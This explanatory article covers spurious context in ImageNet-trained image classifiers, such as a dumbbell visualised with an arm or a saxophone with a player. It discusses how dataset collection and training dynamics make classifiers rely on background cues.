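# Spurious context in learned image classes: why a classifier's saxophone comes with a player

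## What does it mean that a classifier's saxophone comes with a player?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "saxophone", "koala" or "frying pan". It learns to do this from a large collection of photographs that people have already labelled, rather than from rules written by programmers. These photographs seldom show an object on its own. Saxophones often appear with musicians, for example, and koalas in eucalyptus trees. When most pictures under one label share the same surroundings, the classifier can learn those surroundings as part of the label. Machine-learning researchers study this problem under several names, including spurious correlation, shortcut learning and dataset bias.

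One way to find such surroundings is to generate a picture that a trained classifier scores very highly as, say, a dumbbell, and look at what else appears in it. Sometimes the picture also includes an arm or a human figure.

### How a classifier scores a photograph

These classifiers are neural networks, which are made of layers. Each layer does simple arithmetic on the numbers from the layer before it, and the first layer starts with the colour values of the pixels. A layer is made up of units, also called neurons. A unit's output, called its activation, is high when the image contains the pattern the unit responds to. CeSIA's *Observational Methods*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, calls such a pattern a feature and describes the usual progression from edges, colours and textures in the early layers to shapes such as wheels, and then to whole objects such as cars. Writers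 in this field use these terms loosely. For example, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune use "neuron", "unit" and "feature" interchangeably in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019).

The last layer has one output for each label, and that output is the class score, or logit. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues write it in *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) as a weighted sum:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_j w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x) + b_k$$

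Here $x$ is the photograph, $\phi_j(x)$ is the activation of unit $j$ in the next-to-last layer, $w_{kj}$ is the weight that connects this unit to class $k$, and $b_k$ is a constant. An active unit raises the score of the class if its weight is positive and lowers it if its weight is negative. The patterns that raise or lower a class's score make up its class representation. The sum does not distinguish the object from its surroundings. If one unit responds to the flared bell of a saxophone and another to fingers on keys, and both have positive weights, the fingers raise the "saxophone" score just as the bell does.

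The network turns its scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so that the outputs lie between zero and one and add up to one. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so context changes them only if it raises some scores more than others. Suppose, for illustration, that a photograph of a man with a saxophone scores 7 for "saxophone", 5 for "trombone" and 4 for "plunger", and that the man contributes 2 points to each instrument and nothing to the plunger. If these are the only labels, the probability of "saxophone" is 84%. Without the man, the scores are 5, 3 and 4, and the probability drops to 67%. The man helps the network rule out the plunger but not the trombone, which is 2 points behind the saxophone either way.

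A training program adjusts the network's weights little by little, over a great many examples, until the network gives the labels that people gave. The usual training collection is the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, a database of photographs from the web. Each class has roughly 1,300 training photographs, according to Singla, Moayeri and Feizi in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022). InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, is a much-studied network trained on this collection. It processes a photograph in about ten layers and then gives it one of the 1,000 labels, according to Google Research's *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. The label applies to the whole photograph, with no outline around the saxophone.

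### Why a real regularity counts as spurious

The context of a labelled object is everything else in the photograph, such as the player, the stage and the music stand around a saxophone. A core feature is part of the object itself, like the saxophone's body and keys. In *Salient ImageNet* (2021), Singla and Feizi similarly distinguish attributes that are always part of the object from those that are likely to appear with it but aren't part of it. Context is spurious when it tends to appear with a label in the training photographs but isn't part of what the label means, so the two may not appear together in other photographs.

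A player can be spurious context for a saxophone even when the data contains no mistake. Photographers take pictures of people playing saxophones, so a player in the picture does make a saxophone more likely. The player is spurious only because people want the label "saxophone" to mean the instrument itself. The label should still apply to a saxophone on a stand in a shop window, but not to a musician who has put hers down.

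Statisticians use the word differently. They call a correlation spurious when it is not causal and comes from chance or a third factor, as Bell and Wang (2024) explain in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*. One of their examples is the height of the tides and the brightness of the night, which vary together because both depend on the moon. The brightness still predicts the tides fairly well. Bell and Wang read 65 machine-learning papers on the subject and found that very few relied on a causal definition. Researchers objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, it would fail on new data, a human would not use it, or using it could do harm.

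The saxophone player gives mixed results on those tests. A player is irrelevant if the job is to name the instrument. Whether the link holds on new data depends on the data: in concert photographs it probably will, and in a shop's catalogue it probably won't. Humans rely on context too. It is hard to see how relying on the player would cause harm, but Bell and Wang also cite a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays that had learned to recognise a metal token, which technicians place on the patient, instead of signs of disease in the lungs. Technicians at different hospitals place the token in slightly different positions, and the detector used this to predict how common the disease was. Calling a link "spurious" is therefore partly a judgement about purpose, and someone who only sorts concert photographs could reasonably accept a classifier that relies on the player.

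Neuhaus and colleagues concede that a proper definition is difficult, so they distinguish degrees. A bird feeder is correlated with the class "hummingbird" if feeders often appear with hummingbirds but also appear without them. It becomes a spurious feature if the classifier has learned it as a feature of the class, and a harmful one if a feeder alone is enough for the classifier to answer "hummingbird". Similarly, a player can be common in the training photographs of saxophones without affecting the saxophone score, and can raise the score without being enough to earn the label. A generated picture that includes a player is evidence that the player raises the score, but it doesn't establish that the classifier would label a musician without an instrument "saxophone".

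### The dumbbell and the arm

The clearest written account of such a picture concerns a dumbbell and appears in *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015). They asked how to check that a network had learned the right features. Someone who trains a network on pictures of forks hopes it will learn that a fork needs a handle and two to four tines, and will ignore size, colour and orientation. They proposed looking at the network's own version of a fork. Starting from random noise, they changed an image step by step to raise the network's score for the chosen class, while keeping the image statistically similar to natural photographs.

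For several classes this produced recognisable objects. For "dumbbell", a network they had designed themselves produced pictures of dumbbells that also included a weightlifter's muscular arm. The three concluded that the network had "failed to completely distill the essence of a dumbbell". They guessed that its training photographs may never have shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

The guess is plausible, but they did not test it in the post. They gave no count of arms in the training photographs and did not try the network on a dumbbell lying on a bare floor. "Never" is also a stronger claim than the pictures require, since an arm in most of the photographs might have had the same effect. The observation itself is better supported. One network had learned something about arms under the label "dumbbell", and its designers discovered this from a picture.

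Later evidence on dumbbells is patchy. Singla and Feizi's search reported no spurious feature for the class. Neuhaus and colleagues later found one, but it could be a weight rack as easily as an arm. *SpurLens* (2025) looked for misleading cues in multimodal language models, which take in images and text together. Across five models, the strongest cues for "dumbbell" were a kettlebell, a yoga block (for two of the models), a fitness tracker and floor tiles, all of which belong in a gym. The absence of arms does little to refute the 2015 observation, which concerned another kind of model. The candidate cues also came from a list of 32 that GPT-4 had generated for each class, so an arm could rank first only if the list included one.

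### Saxophones, horns and "players as blobs"

Less has been written about the saxophone. Mike Tyka, who co-wrote the dumbbell post, made more class pictures with GoogLeNet in early 2016 and showed them in *Class visualization with bilateral filters*. His classes included a cello, a violin and a saxophone. He then redrew the instruments in the style of a photograph, so some of what the pictures show comes from that photograph and not from the classifier. His text does not mention a player.

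Tyka credited part of his method to Audun Øygard, a programmer who had published code for making class pictures, called *DeepDraw*, along with an album covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Øygard does not discuss the saxophone in his description of the code either. None of these texts contains a written statement that a saxophone class picture includes a player, so the documented example is the dumbbell.

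Øygard came closest in *Peeking inside Convnets* (2016), where he generated pictures for single units instead of whole classes. In a network called VGG-16, he found a unit that seemed to detect a brass instrument, "with players as blobs". This is only suggestive, because the unit sits inside the network, where it may feed several classes, and its picture was generated for that unit rather than for the saxophone score. Øygard also did not name the instrument. It may have been a trombone, since musicians class the saxophone as a woodwind even though it is made of brass. He also found the pictures from VGG-16 much harder to interpret than those from VGG-S, a network with only five convolutional layers (layers that apply the same small pattern detectors all over the image).

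In the last of those five layers, Øygard saw units for brass instruments, ship masts, bottle tops, collars and what looked like people's shoulders. ImageNet has classes for clothing, and a unit that responds to shoulders would be useful for those, so the shoulders may not be leftovers from photographs of people holding things. Faces came out badly, and next to a sharp collar he got a "spooky flesh-colored blob". He suspected either that this was an artefact of his method or that the network had not needed, or had lacked the capacity, to learn faces in detail. Either explanation would also account for the blob-like players in VGG-16.

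Øygard counted around 50 dog-related units among the 512 in that layer, but only one that clearly detected cat features. Aaron Hertzmann gives a likely reason in *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* (2020). The organisers of the ImageNet challenge wanted to test fine distinctions as well as coarse ones and chose dog breeds for the fine ones, so dogs make up 12% of the challenge set. The match between roughly 10% of the units and 12% of the data is loose, and Øygard counted by eye, but it fits the idea that a network's units follow the make-up of its training photographs. However, ImageNet has labels for dogs but not for the saxophone's player, so the dog count can't settle whether unlabelled things that appear alongside a labelled object affect the units in a similar way.

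Another of Øygard's pictures, in *Drawing with GoogLeNet* (2015), shows a gorilla that appears to play a French horn. The picture is weaker evidence than it looks, because Øygard deliberately generated the two classes close together and showed only the best of the mixtures he tried.

More recent networks also use spurious context to recognize classes. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) examines a vision transformer, a newer design than GoogLeNet or VGG, and finds a feature for a tennis court or tennis player among those that contribute to the class "racket". The researchers picked this feature out by hand, from a class that they already knew had a spurious companion. Serre Lab's *LENS Project*, a website, covers every ImageNet class and shows the ten most important concepts for each in a network called ResNet50. Each concept's importance score is its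 percentage share of the class's logits, summed over all the images that the network assigns to the class. The concepts for "espresso" include black coffee, foam, latte art and a handle, and Serre Lab marks the handle as a bias.

Suppose a saxophone picture does show a player. How many of the training photographs contain one, and why did training keep the player as part of the class? Does the classifier rely on the player when it labels an ordinary photograph, or would the instrument alone be enough? How does it label a photograph of a saxophone lying alone on a bed?

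## Why do the training images show saxophones with players?

The people who built ImageNet chose a list of concepts, searched the web for existing pictures of each one, and paid workers to pick out the pictures that matched. They never asked for pictures of saxophones without players. The full collection has 14,197,122 images of 21,841 concepts, according to *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019), and the 1,000-class version is about a tenth of it.

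### How a word became 1,300 photographs

The concepts come from WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms and places each group under a more general one, so that "whippet" sits under "dog". The builders sent these words to several search engines. *Neglected Free Lunch* (2023), which describes a replication of the procedure, lists Google, MSN, Yahoo and Flickr. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) explains that the builders found enough pictures by searching for every synonym of a class, adding the name of the parent class ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet"), and repeating the searches in other languages. These queries varied the object's name but not its setting, although searches in other languages may have turned up different settings by accident. Each picture also got its label from the query that found it, before anyone had looked at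 the picture.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then checked the results. Each worker saw one concept at a time, with a definition, a link to Wikipedia and a grid of candidate pictures, and selected every picture that contained the object. Workers had instructions to ignore clutter and anything that partly hid the object. A picture entered the collection if a convincing majority of workers selected it. A picture of someone playing a saxophone easily passes this check, as it should, because it contains a saxophone.

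The workers checking the images could only remove pictures, so if a search for "saxophone" returned few instruments lying on beds or hanging in shop windows, they could not add more. The check was also weak at its own task. When Tsipras and colleagues repeated it, workers accepted some other label at least as often as the ImageNet label for nearly 40% of the images. The team concluded that the search results, including any errors and biases, may largely determine what a class contains.

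In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, the challenge's organisers, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), regarded clutter as a sign of realism rather than a defect, as Tsipras and colleagues point out. This is reasonable, because if every saxophone had come from a shop's catalogue, the white background would have been the spurious context instead. But clutter that varies from picture to picture is much less of a problem than a player who appears in many of them.

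*Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) distinguishes two ways such regularities get into a collection. Selection bias means the collection favours certain kinds of images, such as those a keyword search returns. Capture bias means photographers tend to photograph an object in similar ways. Both probably help explain why the saxophone appears with a player. People photograph saxophones at concerts, and a web page about a concert is a likely place for a search engine to find the word "saxophone" near a picture.

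### How many images contain people or other objects?

A count of faces gives a rough idea of how often players appear. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) located the faces in the collection so that they could blur them to protect people's privacy. They ran Amazon's face detector on 1,431,093 images and had Mechanical Turk workers correct the results. They found 562,626 faces in 243,198 images, or 17% of the total, although only three of the 1,000 classes are kinds of people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player).

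The share varies enormously between classes, from 0.1% for the rock beauty, a saltwater fish, to 97.5% for the bridegroom. In 106 classes, more than half of the images show a face. Yang and colleagues also give figures for groups of related classes:

| Group | Classes | Images with a face |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 49 | 58.90% |
| Musical instruments | 26 | 47.64% |
| Wheeled vehicles | 44 | 35.30% |
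| Insects | 27 | 1.81% |
| Birds | 59 | 1.69% |

Faces are almost three times as common in pictures of musical instruments as in the collection as a whole. The rate for instruments is an average over 26 classes, and the saxophone could be well above or below it. If the saxophone were average, about 620 of its roughly 1,300 photographs would show a face. The steel drum, basketball and volleyball were among the ten classes in which the detector found the most faces. In photographs of harmonicas, faces cover an average of 29% of the box around the instrument, so it would be hard to crop the player out.

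Counting faces is an imperfect way to count players. The count misses a pair of hands on the keys, a musician seen from behind, and a weightlifter's arm like the one in the 2015 dumbbell pictures, and it includes people in the audience. The face annotations are fairly accurate. In 20 classes that Yang and colleagues chose because they were difficult, the corrected annotations missed about one face per 50 images.

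Tsipras and colleagues counted the objects in 10,000 ImageNet images, ten from each class. For each image, they made a short list of plausible labels from the original label and the guesses of ten classifiers. Workers then picked a label for every distinct object and said which object was the main one. They found objects from two or more ImageNet classes in 2,156 of the images. In 650 of those, most workers thought the main object was something other than the labelled one. These counts leave out most people, because ImageNet has so few classes for them. A photo of a saxophonist on a stage would count among the 2,156 only because "stage" is a class.

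Some of these pairings occur often. Photographs of the class "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, often show a soldier in uniform, and "military uniform" is another ImageNet class. Workers tended to see the uniform as the main object, yet classifiers still predicted "pickelhaube". Tsipras and colleagues think the classifiers had probably learned that uniforms often appear in pictures labelled "pickelhaube", but that spiked helmets don't often appear in pictures labelled "military uniform". That is plausible, but a spiked helmet is so distinctive that a classifier that used only the helmet would make the same prediction.

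### People behind fences and landscapes in sunglasses

Two researchers who combine computer science with visual studies looked for habits like these using class visualisation, the method behind the dumbbell pictures. They generated pictures for several classes with InceptionV3, an ImageNet-trained successor to GoogLeNet, and chose by hand the ones that showed something unexpected.

The picture for "fence" had the regular geometry of a fence but also seemed to include people confined behind it. This suggested that many of the training photographs showed such scenes. The researchers went through the 1,300 images in the class and found some people behind fences, but not many.

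Context can apparently enter a class picture even when most of the training photographs lack it, so the dumbbell photographs needn't all have included an arm either. People behind wire mesh may be uncommon in photographs of fences but much rarer under every other label, so their presence would help a classifier recognize fences. A player could likewise appear in the saxophone class picture even if only a minority of ImageNet's saxophone photographs include one.

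The evidence is limited because the researchers gave no exact count of the people and had selected the picture for being striking. They inferred that a photograph of a person behind a fence would look more fence-like to the classifier, but they didn't compare its scores with and without the person. They also ran a Google reverse image search on one photograph from the class, in which the person was much more prominent than the fence. Google returned the Wikipedia article on chain-link fencing. They considered a connection between Google's algorithm and ImageNet likely but impossible to verify. The search result is weak evidence for one, since the photograph did contain a fence and Google might have recognised it without ImageNet.

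The picture for "sunglass" mixed sunglasses with body parts and, more surprisingly, with landscapes that seemed to be reflected in the lenses. Checking the training images gave a clearer result here. The class leans heavily towards close-ups of sunglasses that also show the surrounding landscape, the photographer, or both. Amateurs and stock-photo agencies both favour this type of photograph, so the classifier learned the landscape as part of the class.

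At first, the two researchers took these landscapes for deserts. The training photographs did not support this, and they concluded that the deserts came from their own interpretation of the picture. They were right that it showed a landscape but wrong about which kind, and they could tell only because they had the training images. A blurry figure next to a generated saxophone calls for the same caution. It may well be a person, but we would have to check the photographs to tell whether it is a jazz musician or a member of a marching band.

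### Why test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem

Researchers normally test a classifier on photographs that were not used to train it. ImageNet has a validation set for this, with 50 images per class. But ImageNet's builders collected the validation images by the same procedure as the training images, so players should appear with saxophones about as often in both sets.

A classifier that recognises every saxophone with a player and misses every saxophone without one still gets 90% of the class right if 45 of the 50 test photographs include a player. Its five errors look like ordinary mistakes unless someone sorts the photographs by whether they contain a player. Relying on the player can even improve the score, for example when the stage is dark and the instrument is half hidden.

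Torralba and Efros trained a separate "car" classifier on each of six image collections and tested it on all six. They measured average precision, which is high when pictures with a car rank above pictures without one. The average was 53.4% when the test images came from the same collection as the training images, and 27.5% when they came from the other five. The classifier trained on ImageNet fell from 57.4% to 34.4%. These classifiers were much simpler than modern neural networks, and the collections differed in viewpoint and style as well as context, so one can't attribute the whole drop to context. A "person" classifier trained on ImageNet even scored higher on average on the other collections than on ImageNet, mostly because two of them were very easy. Still, a classifier's score on one collection was a poor guide to its score on another.

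### Can a program tell which collection a photograph came from?

If large image collections were fair samples of the visual world, they should be hard to tell apart. Torralba and Efros tested this with a game called Name That Dataset. They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each of twelve collections to identify which collection an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. They repeated the experiment with images from five collections, cropped to show only cars, and the classifier was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The cars themselves differed: Caltech's mostly faced sideways, and many of ImageNet's were racing cars. So a collection can be recognisable even after most of the background is removed.

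Collections have since grown far larger. Liu and He (*A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, 2024) played the game with YFCC (100 million images from Flickr), CC (12 million images with captions from the internet) and DataComp (a billion images with captions from a crawl of the web). They trained a neural network on a million images from each, and it identified the source of new images 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. When they replaced DataComp with ImageNet, accuracy rose to 92.7%. With six collections, accuracy was still 69.2%.

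As a control, Liu and He also divided a single collection at random into several pretend collections and trained the network to tell them apart. With enough images, the network could no longer do this, because it could only memorise which image belonged where. The real collections must therefore differ in some general way. Liu and He argued that the differences include content, partly because the features the network learned from telling the real collections apart were also useful for recognising objects. Their result didn't show what the differences were, and *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) set out to identify them.

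Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, dispute that content explains much of the accuracy. In Liu and He's own results for the three web collections, twenty human experts scored only 45.4%, while a tiny network with 7,000 adjustable numbers reached 72.4%. Saleknia and Sabokrou thought it unlikely that so small a network understood the pictures better than the experts did. They noticed that the original images differed in size between collections. Researchers resize all the images to one size before training, but resizing leaves faint traces that depend on the original size.

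To test this, they generated meaningless textures and gave them to three networks that had learned the game. Of 1,000 textures that measured 100 by 100 pixels, a size typical of DataComp, the networks assigned between 746 and 831 to DataComp. Of 1,000 textures at 640 by 640 pixels, a size more common in CC, they assigned about half to CC. When Saleknia and Sabokrou disrupted the traces by shrinking every real image to 112 pixels and enlarging it again, accuracy fell from around 85% to around 70%. This step also destroys fine detail, which may account for some of the loss.

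They then tried to measure differences in content alone. They used DINOv2, a network trained without labels, to describe each image, and had a program sort the descriptions into three groups without using the images' source collections. The groups matched the collections for 46.95% of the images. Saleknia and Sabokrou call this close to chance, which slightly understates the match, since chance is 33.3%. Their method could also miss real differences. It sorts images by whatever varies most, perhaps people versus landscapes, and two collections could contain similar amounts of both but combine them differently. The match stayed poor when they tried anywhere from two to ten groups. They make a good case that the 84.7% overstates how much the collections differ in content, but the size of the difference remains uncertain.

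None of these experiments examined saxophones, and the game can't detect a habit that all the collections share. Torralba and Efros noted that photographers' habits might be similar everywhere. If people on Flickr and on the rest of the web all prefer to photograph saxophones with players, the player doesn't help identify which collection a picture came from. Two collections could then be impossible to tell apart and still both contain very few saxophones without players. Gathering a billion pictures instead of a million brings in more of the rare ones, such as a saxophone on a bed, but doesn't change their share of the total.

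## Why does training make the player part of the class?

The labels don't mark where the saxophone is in each image, so training can give weight to any feature that helps separate saxophone images from others, including the curve of the instrument and the person blowing into it.

### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1% of images contain a saxophone. A shape detector inside the network fires on 90% of the saxophone images and 0.5% of the others. Players appear in 80% of the saxophone images and 20% of the others. Within each group, the detector fires equally often with and without a player.

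The calculation is easiest with odds, meaning the probability that an image shows a saxophone divided by the probability that it doesn't. For an image picked at random, the odds are 1 to 99. The detector fires 180 times as often on saxophones as on other images, so when it fires, the odds rise to 180 to 99. Players are four times as common in saxophone images, so a player in the picture multiplies the odds by four. The absence of a player divides them by four, because only 20% of saxophone images lack one, compared with 80% of the others. Logarithms turn these multiplications into additions, which is the form that a class score takes:

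$$\ln\frac{P(\text{saxophone})}{P(\text{other})} = \ln\frac{1}{99} + \ln 180 \pm \ln 4$$

The player adds ln 4, or 1.39, to the log-odds, and its absence subtracts the same amount. When the detector fires, the probability of "saxophone" is 88% with a player and 31% without one. A player alone isn't enough to produce the label, because the probability is only 0.4% when a player is in the picture but the detector doesn't fire.

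Suppose the classifier answers "saxophone" whenever the probability is above 50%. It then needs both the detector and the player. A classifier that ignored players would need only the detector, since odds of 180 to 99 are a probability of 65%. In 100,000 images, of which 1,000 show a saxophone, the two classifiers would make these errors:

| Classifier | Saxophones missed | False alarms | All errors |
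|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores players | 100 | 495 | 595 |
| Uses players | 280 | 99 | 379 |

The classifier that uses players finds only 72% of the saxophones instead of 90%, but it makes over a third fewer errors because it avoids most of the false alarms. In a collection where only 10% of the saxophones had players, the detector would still fire on 90% of the saxophones, but the classifier would find just 9%.

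In practice, training minimises a loss rather than the number of errors, because a tiny change to a weight usually leaves the number of errors unchanged. The loss is most often cross-entropy, which for each image is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the right label. When the detector fires on a saxophone, a classifier that ignores players has a loss of 0.44. A classifier that uses them has a loss of 0.13 if there is a player and 1.16 if there isn't. Four in five saxophones have a player, so the average loss falls to 0.34. Using the player therefore lowers the loss, even though the classifier would have labelled most of these saxophones correctly without it.

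### Why only the excess over rival classes counts

The player's effect depends on which labels are compared, as with the trombone and the plunger earlier. Suppose that players also appear in 80% of trombone images, but in only 2% of teapot images. A player is then equally likely with a saxophone or a trombone, so it adds ln 1 = 0 to the log-odds between them. It adds ln 40, or 3.69, to the log-odds of either saxophone or trombone over teapot.

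Yang and colleagues' face counts for ImageNet give a rough idea of how much the classes differ. Faces are about 28 times as common in photographs of musical instruments as in photographs of birds, but somewhat less common than in photographs of clothing. If nothing else differed, a face should count strongly for an instrument over a bird and slightly for a garment over an instrument.

The same arithmetic applies to the people behind fences. Suppose, again with invented figures, that they appear in 10% of fence photographs and 0.1% of all others. Seeing a person behind wire adds 4.61 to the log-odds of "fence", while seeing no one there subtracts only 0.10. A classifier could therefore respond strongly to the person and still recognise most fences without one.

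A network also learns context faster when it appears much more often in one class than in others. *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (2022) estimates, for a simplified network with two classes, that the time needed to learn a feature is inversely proportional to the difference between its frequencies in the two classes. That difference is 60 percentage points for the invented saxophone player and 9.9 points for the people behind fences, so the people behind fences would take about six times as long to learn. The paper gives only a sketch of the proof for this estimate.

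### When the object alone would be enough

In the worked example, the player makes up for an imperfect shape detector. If the detector fired on every saxophone and on nothing else, a classifier could ignore the player without losing accuracy. But networks often rely on context even then. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) set out to explain why in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*.

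They studied tasks deliberately made as easy as possible. The object always reveals the label, and a simple linear rule can separate the classes. The background has only two values and, within each class, is unrelated to the details of the object. Their running example uses images of cows, mostly on grass, and camels, mostly on sand. The majority group contains the images whose background matches the label, and the minority group contains the cows on sand and the camels on grass.

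Correlation alone doesn't explain the problem. Nagarajan and colleagues first studied the max-margin classifier on a toy dataset with one point for each combination of animal and background. The max-margin classifier is the linear classifier that leaves the widest gap between its boundary and the nearest training examples. Equivalently, it has the smallest weights that still put every training example at least one unit on the correct side. On the toy dataset, it gives the background no weight, however rare the exceptions to the usual pairing of animal and background are.

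Real images differ from this toy dataset in having what the researchers call a geometric skew. When they trained linear classifiers on more and more images of handwritten digits, the weights needed to separate the classes kept growing. They suspected that larger samples contain more hard cases, but left this unexplained. Because of this growth, classifying the majority group by the object alone needs large weights, while small weights are enough for the few images in the minority group. A classifier can therefore keep its weights smaller overall by using the background for the majority and the object for the exceptions.

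Their first theorem bounds the weight $w_{\text{sp}}$ that the max-margin classifier gives to the background:

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

Here $r$ is the size of the weights needed to classify the minority group by the object, divided by the size needed for the whole collection. If $r$ is 0.04, the background's weight is at least 0.6. As exceptions become rarer, $r$ approaches zero and this lower bound approaches one. When the bound is near one, swapping the background can move an image from one unit on the correct side of the boundary to about one unit on the wrong side. If $r$ is close to one, the upper bound on the background's weight is close to zero.

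This suggests that if only a few saxophone photographs lack players, they may do little to teach the network about the instrument. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) describes a similar outcome in a linear task with a perfectly reliable core feature. The trained model used the shortcut for the images where it worked and overfitted to the rest, fitting those particular images without learning a rule that would carry over to new ones. The final training loss was around one billionth, so stalled training wasn't the cause.

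Nagarajan and colleagues called their other mechanism a statistical skew, which arises because training stops after a limited time. At the start, every image has about the same loss, so the first steps follow the average over all images. They increase the background's weight in proportion to $2p-1$, where $p$ is the share of images in which the background agrees with the label. In the worked example, the player agrees with the label in 80% of the images, so the increase is 60% of its maximum. Later steps can undo this, but the losses are small by then, so the corrections are small too. The background's influence relative to the object's shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln *t*, where *t* is the training time, so it takes a million steps to fall to half its level at 1,000 steps.

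To isolate the effect of frequency in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of every image, one with a spurious feature that matched the label and one with a feature that contradicted it. They then duplicated the matching copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Because duplicates contain nothing new, this changed how often the network saw each kind of image but not the geometry of the data. In tasks with handwritten digits and small photographs, networks trained on the duplicated collection relied more on the spurious feature than those trained on the balanced one. The theorems cover only linear classifiers, and the researchers stressed that no single mechanism explains every failure.

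### Simple features and large ones

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) examines a different cause, which is that standard training tends to find simple rules. Researchers had often credited this tendency, called simplicity bias, for the success of neural networks on new data. The paper defines simplicity exactly for artificial data: a feature is simpler if a boundary with fewer straight pieces can separate the classes using that feature alone. Shah and colleagues trained networks on data in which one simple feature and many complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. The networks relied entirely on the simple feature, even when there were 249 complex ones. Scrambling all the complex features did not change the networks' answers.

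They also built images by stacking a handwritten digit on top of a photograph. One class had a zero above a car, and the other had a one above a truck. Four standard networks, including GoogLeNet, reached 100% accuracy using only the digit, although GoogLeNet could tell the cars from the trucks 95.4% of the time when the photograph was the only cue.

In another experiment, the simple feature was correct for only 95% of the examples, while each complex feature was correct for all of them. Networks trained on only the complex features reached 100% accuracy on new data. Networks trained with the simple feature included relied on it exclusively and reached only about 95%, even after a search for better training settings. So simplicity bias can lower accuracy even on new data of the same kind as the training data. This experiment used fairly small networks and artificial data, so it does not show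 that classifiers trained on photographs lose accuracy in the same way.

It is also unclear whether simplicity bias applies to a saxophone's player. A handwritten digit is much simpler than a truck, but a person isn't obviously simpler than a saxophone, since people vary in pose and clothing. Shah and colleagues only hypothesised that spurious features tend to be simple. Players do have the advantage of usually taking up more of the photograph than the saxophone.

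In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of size. They distinguished a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). In one experiment, each image showed a square and a circle, and each shape's colour helped predict the label. When the circle was larger, a ResNet-18 network relied on the circle's colour more than the statistically best classifier would have, even if the square's colour was a better predictor.

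The researchers found a similar excess with pictures of water birds and land birds. The bird itself was a 99% reliable clue, but the network still responded to changes in the background's reliability far more than the best classifier would have. It recognised more birds on mismatched backgrounds when the researchers made the bird larger or removed patches or colour from the background.

Hermann and colleagues also derived a trade-off between a feature's reliability and its availability for a simplified network with one hidden layer. Suppose the saxophone alone gives the right answer 90% of the time and the player alone 80%. By their formula, the network becomes more sensitive to the player than to the saxophone once the player is about 1.5 times as available. The derivation depends on several approximations, and nobody has measured availability for real saxophones. Still, the trade-off shows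 how a large player could outweigh a smaller but more reliable instrument.

### Does longer training or more data help?

Recent theory suggests that the answer depends largely on how common the exceptions are. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a small neural network throughout training. The label depended on whether two numbers differed, so neither number alone could predict it. A third number, the spurious feature, usually matched the label. The network learned the spurious feature first, and exponentially fast. When exceptions were extremely rare, this feature then hindered the network from learning the true rule. The network ended up classifying nearly all of the majority correctly and nearly all of the exceptions incorrectly, even after seeing enough data to learn the true rule had the spurious feature been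 absent.

In one simulation with 10% exceptions, the network still made little progress in learning the true rule. With more exceptions, some units began to learn it after about 500 steps, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly, although the spurious feature remained in other units.

LaBonte and Muthukumar also worked through an idealised case with a single unit, which connects neatly to the saxophone example. If a share $\lambda$ of the examples are exceptions, the spurious feature's contribution first settles at

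$$\gamma^* = \ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

With 20% exceptions, this is ln 4, the amount the player contributes in the worked example. Training finds the correct weight for the player before it learns the object. The object's feature then grows at the rate $2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma^*$, which is 0.44 for 20% exceptions but only 0.09 for 1%. If this carried over to real classifiers, photographs of saxophones without players would matter far more than their number suggests, because they cause the classifier to learn the instrument.

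*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) gives a related account. Once a network has learned a shortcut well, the examples that fit the shortcut produce very small corrections. The exceptions then contribute a larger share of each training step, which can be enough for a capable network to overcome its simplicity bias. This doesn't contradict the statistical skew, because the corrections from the exceptions can be relatively large and still take a very long time to overcome the shortcut.

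Other results support the early advantage of spurious features but suggest that the data alone don't determine it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a simplified network learns the spurious feature faster than the core one early in training. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) finds that reliance on spurious features also depends on regularisation, which penalises large weights. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that networks depend less on spurious features when training changes their weights in larger steps. That paper concentrates on tasks where the core feature is perfectly informative, so the benefit may not extend to photographs in which the saxophone is hard to see.

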